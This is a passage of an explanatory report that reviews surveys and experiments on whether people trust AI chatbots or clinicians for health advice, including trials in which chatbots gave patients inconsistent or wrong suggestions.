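Even this narrower finding comes from an unusual group. Of the 294 participants whose ratings counted in the three experiments, 250 (85%) were under 50, and only eight were 65 or older. All were recruited through the website Prolific. *Laypeople’s Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, a survey that also recruited there, warns that the site's members tend to be good with technology and may be more likely than others to use language models. Even so, most of the survey's respondents turned to search engines first for health questions and found them more useful than language models.

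This could bias the MIT results in either direction. People who are comfortable with technology may be more willing to trust a machine, or they may know more about its failings. Older people may defer more to doctors, but some have lived with an illness for decades and could quickly recognise a bad answer about it.

The participants were also not asking about their own illnesses, so, as Shekar and colleagues point out, they lacked a patient's emotional investment and knowledge of the condition. Someone who has had headaches for four years knows which treatments have failed and might dismiss an answer that a stranger finds complete. Fear could instead make a reassuring answer more attractive.

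Participants also could not reply to the ten answers they read. A follow-up question might have exposed a weak answer or made it more convincing, and the study cannot show which happens more often.

### Larger studies that name the source

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) tested trust in AI as a source much more directly. The researchers surveyed 1,502 US adults in July 2025 and told each that some health advice came from a registered nurse on an online patient portal, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT. The advice was the same whichever source was named. Every participant read three conversations, about whether to eat eggs with high cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze one's eggs.

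Participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice in the first two conversations at an average of 3.53 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse's and 3.21 for ChatGPT's. They also agreed more strongly that the person should take the nurse's advice, by about 0.15 points on a four-point scale. Both differences were significant. The two AI sources did not differ significantly, even though the AI nurse had special medical training.

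Landrum and colleagues excluded participants who could not name the source when asked. The remaining participants had therefore noticed the label, which the MIT team cannot show for its own participants, but the exclusion probably makes the effect of the source look larger than it would be among careless readers. They also used a nurse rather than a doctor. A doctor would probably have done at least as well, but they did not test this.

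The researchers also varied whether the advice was what people would expect. All of it was accurate, but some was surprising, such as a recommendation to treat chest discomfort as acid reflux when the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Surprising advice averaged 3.12 for credibility, compared with 3.46 for expected advice. That gap was about as wide as the one between the nurse and the AI sources. The effect was similar whoever gave the advice, and it was more than twice as large for chest discomfort as for cholesterol.

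These averages are the best support for a weaker version of the headline. They suggest that accurate but surprising advice from a nurse and expected advice from ChatGPT would both score about 3.4. If an AI's mistake agrees with common sense and the truth does not, some people may well believe the mistake because it sounds right, not because they prefer AI. Landrum and colleagues did not test false advice, though, so this remains a guess.

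The headline may also fit some people better than others. Participants who were sceptical of medicine, believing for example that they understood their health better than most doctors, tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent. Landrum and colleagues consider this their most important finding, but the correlation was weak (0.18), so scepticism accounts for only about 3% of the variation in those ratings. The pattern also did not appear for ChatGPT, although it should have if sceptics simply see AI as an alternative to the medical establishment.

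In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked instead what makes people accept AI in their care. In a survey that ran from December 2024 to 1 January 2025, 3,000 US adults imagined visiting a clinic where a booth would photograph their rash and an AI model would give a first diagnosis. Each person made six choices, each between two versions of the visit. The versions varied at random in six features, including how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, and whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the AI.

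A clinician's presence made people 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit, and FDA approval added 11.1 points. Performance had the largest effect. AI that was better than a specialist added 32.5 points compared with AI that was worse than a general practitioner.

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance matters most, and Wadley repeats this in *The algorithm will see you now?*, a University of Michigan article. But the 32.5 points are the difference between the worst AI and the best. AI as good as a general practitioner added 19.1 points, and going from there to better than a specialist added another 13.4, less than a clinician's presence did. If everyone assumed that a clinic's AI was at least as good as a family doctor, the clinician could easily matter more than the AI's performance.

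Every visit in the survey involved AI, so the results can't show whether people prefer AI to a doctor alone. They do show that people want a clinician nearby when AI is involved. Bracic and colleagues cite the MIT study when they suggest that human oversight may increase trust in medical AI, which is nearly the reverse of the January headline. The MIT study is weak support for their suggestion too, because participants trusted answers labeled "doctor assisted by AI" no more than those labeled "AI". The two results may differ because a clinician in the room can look at the rash, while people reading a labeled answer can't tell what the doctor did.

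People in the Michigan survey were also told how good the AI was, which patients seldom know. The MIT results suggest that patients who have to judge an AI by its answers will often fail to notice when it is performing badly.

### Where people go for medical advice

Surveys of people's behavior don't show that AI has replaced doctors. Gallup's *Four Ways Americans Seek Medical Advice* reports that in a November 2025 survey, 73% of US adults said they turned to doctors or other professionals at a practice they regularly visit. Websites of established medical authorities were used by 53%, and AI by only 16%, the same share as social media. Respondents could name several sources.

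Other surveys found more use of AI, but people still turned to health professionals more often. PBS reports a Pew Research Center survey in which about 85% of adults got health information from health care providers at least sometimes and about 20% from chatbots. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, a poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that about 80% had sought information from a health professional in the past year and about 30% from AI. The AI figures differ partly because of how the questions were worded, since more people will have tried a chatbot once in a year than would name it as somewhere they turn for advice.

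These surveys measure use, and people can use a source without trusting it more than the alternatives. PBS reports that a small but significant share of respondents in a Gallup study used AI because care was too expensive or inconvenient. West Health (2026) found that a quarter of US adults had used AI for health information or advice, and that more than half of recent users did so in addition to seeing a doctor, either before or after the visit. However, KFF found that younger adults, the age group the MIT team mostly recruited, were more likely than older adults to have used AI for health advice without following up with a doctor.

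Openness to AI may even be falling. In *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice*, CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, cites a poll of 1,007 adults in which 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. It also reports that, according to Pew, half of Americans find it at least somewhat difficult to judge whether health information is accurate. The MIT participants had the same difficulty, whether or not they were aware of it.

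### What people do with a chatbot's advice

Of these studies, the experiment with written medical cases that the American Academy of Family Physicians described comes closest to observing trust in practice. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

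Participants read one or two of ten cases, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They chose the level of care each patient needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

Chatbot users named a relevant condition in about a third of cases. The control group did significantly better, with odds of success 1.76 times as high, which puts its success rate at a little under half.

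The transcripts show that participants did not accept everything the chatbots told them. The chatbots mentioned at least one relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so participants left out a correct suggestion about as often as they adopted one. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which 34% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

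This fits the MIT finding better than it fits the headline. In both studies, people had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones, but in this one they often discarded good advice as a result. It is not clear that they distrusted the advice, since they may have forgotten a suggested condition by the end of the conversation or not realised that it mattered.

The trial had no group that could consult a doctor, so it can't show whether anyone would have believed a chatbot over a doctor. It used models from 2024. Newer models score higher on medical tests, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether that would help real users, because test scores poorly predicted how people did with the models in the trial.

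On their project page for the trial, Bean and colleagues write that people are "better off" using online searches or their own judgement. That is true for naming conditions, but the chatbot groups and the control group did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. About 43% of all participants' choices of care level were correct, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

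The researchers also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the chatbot needed, and only seven of those users added symptoms later. In the wider set of conversations, two people described the symptoms of bleeding on the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Some participants gave reasons for their choices that would worry the MIT team, such as "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another participant apparently held back information on purpose, then used it to test the conditions the chatbot suggested.
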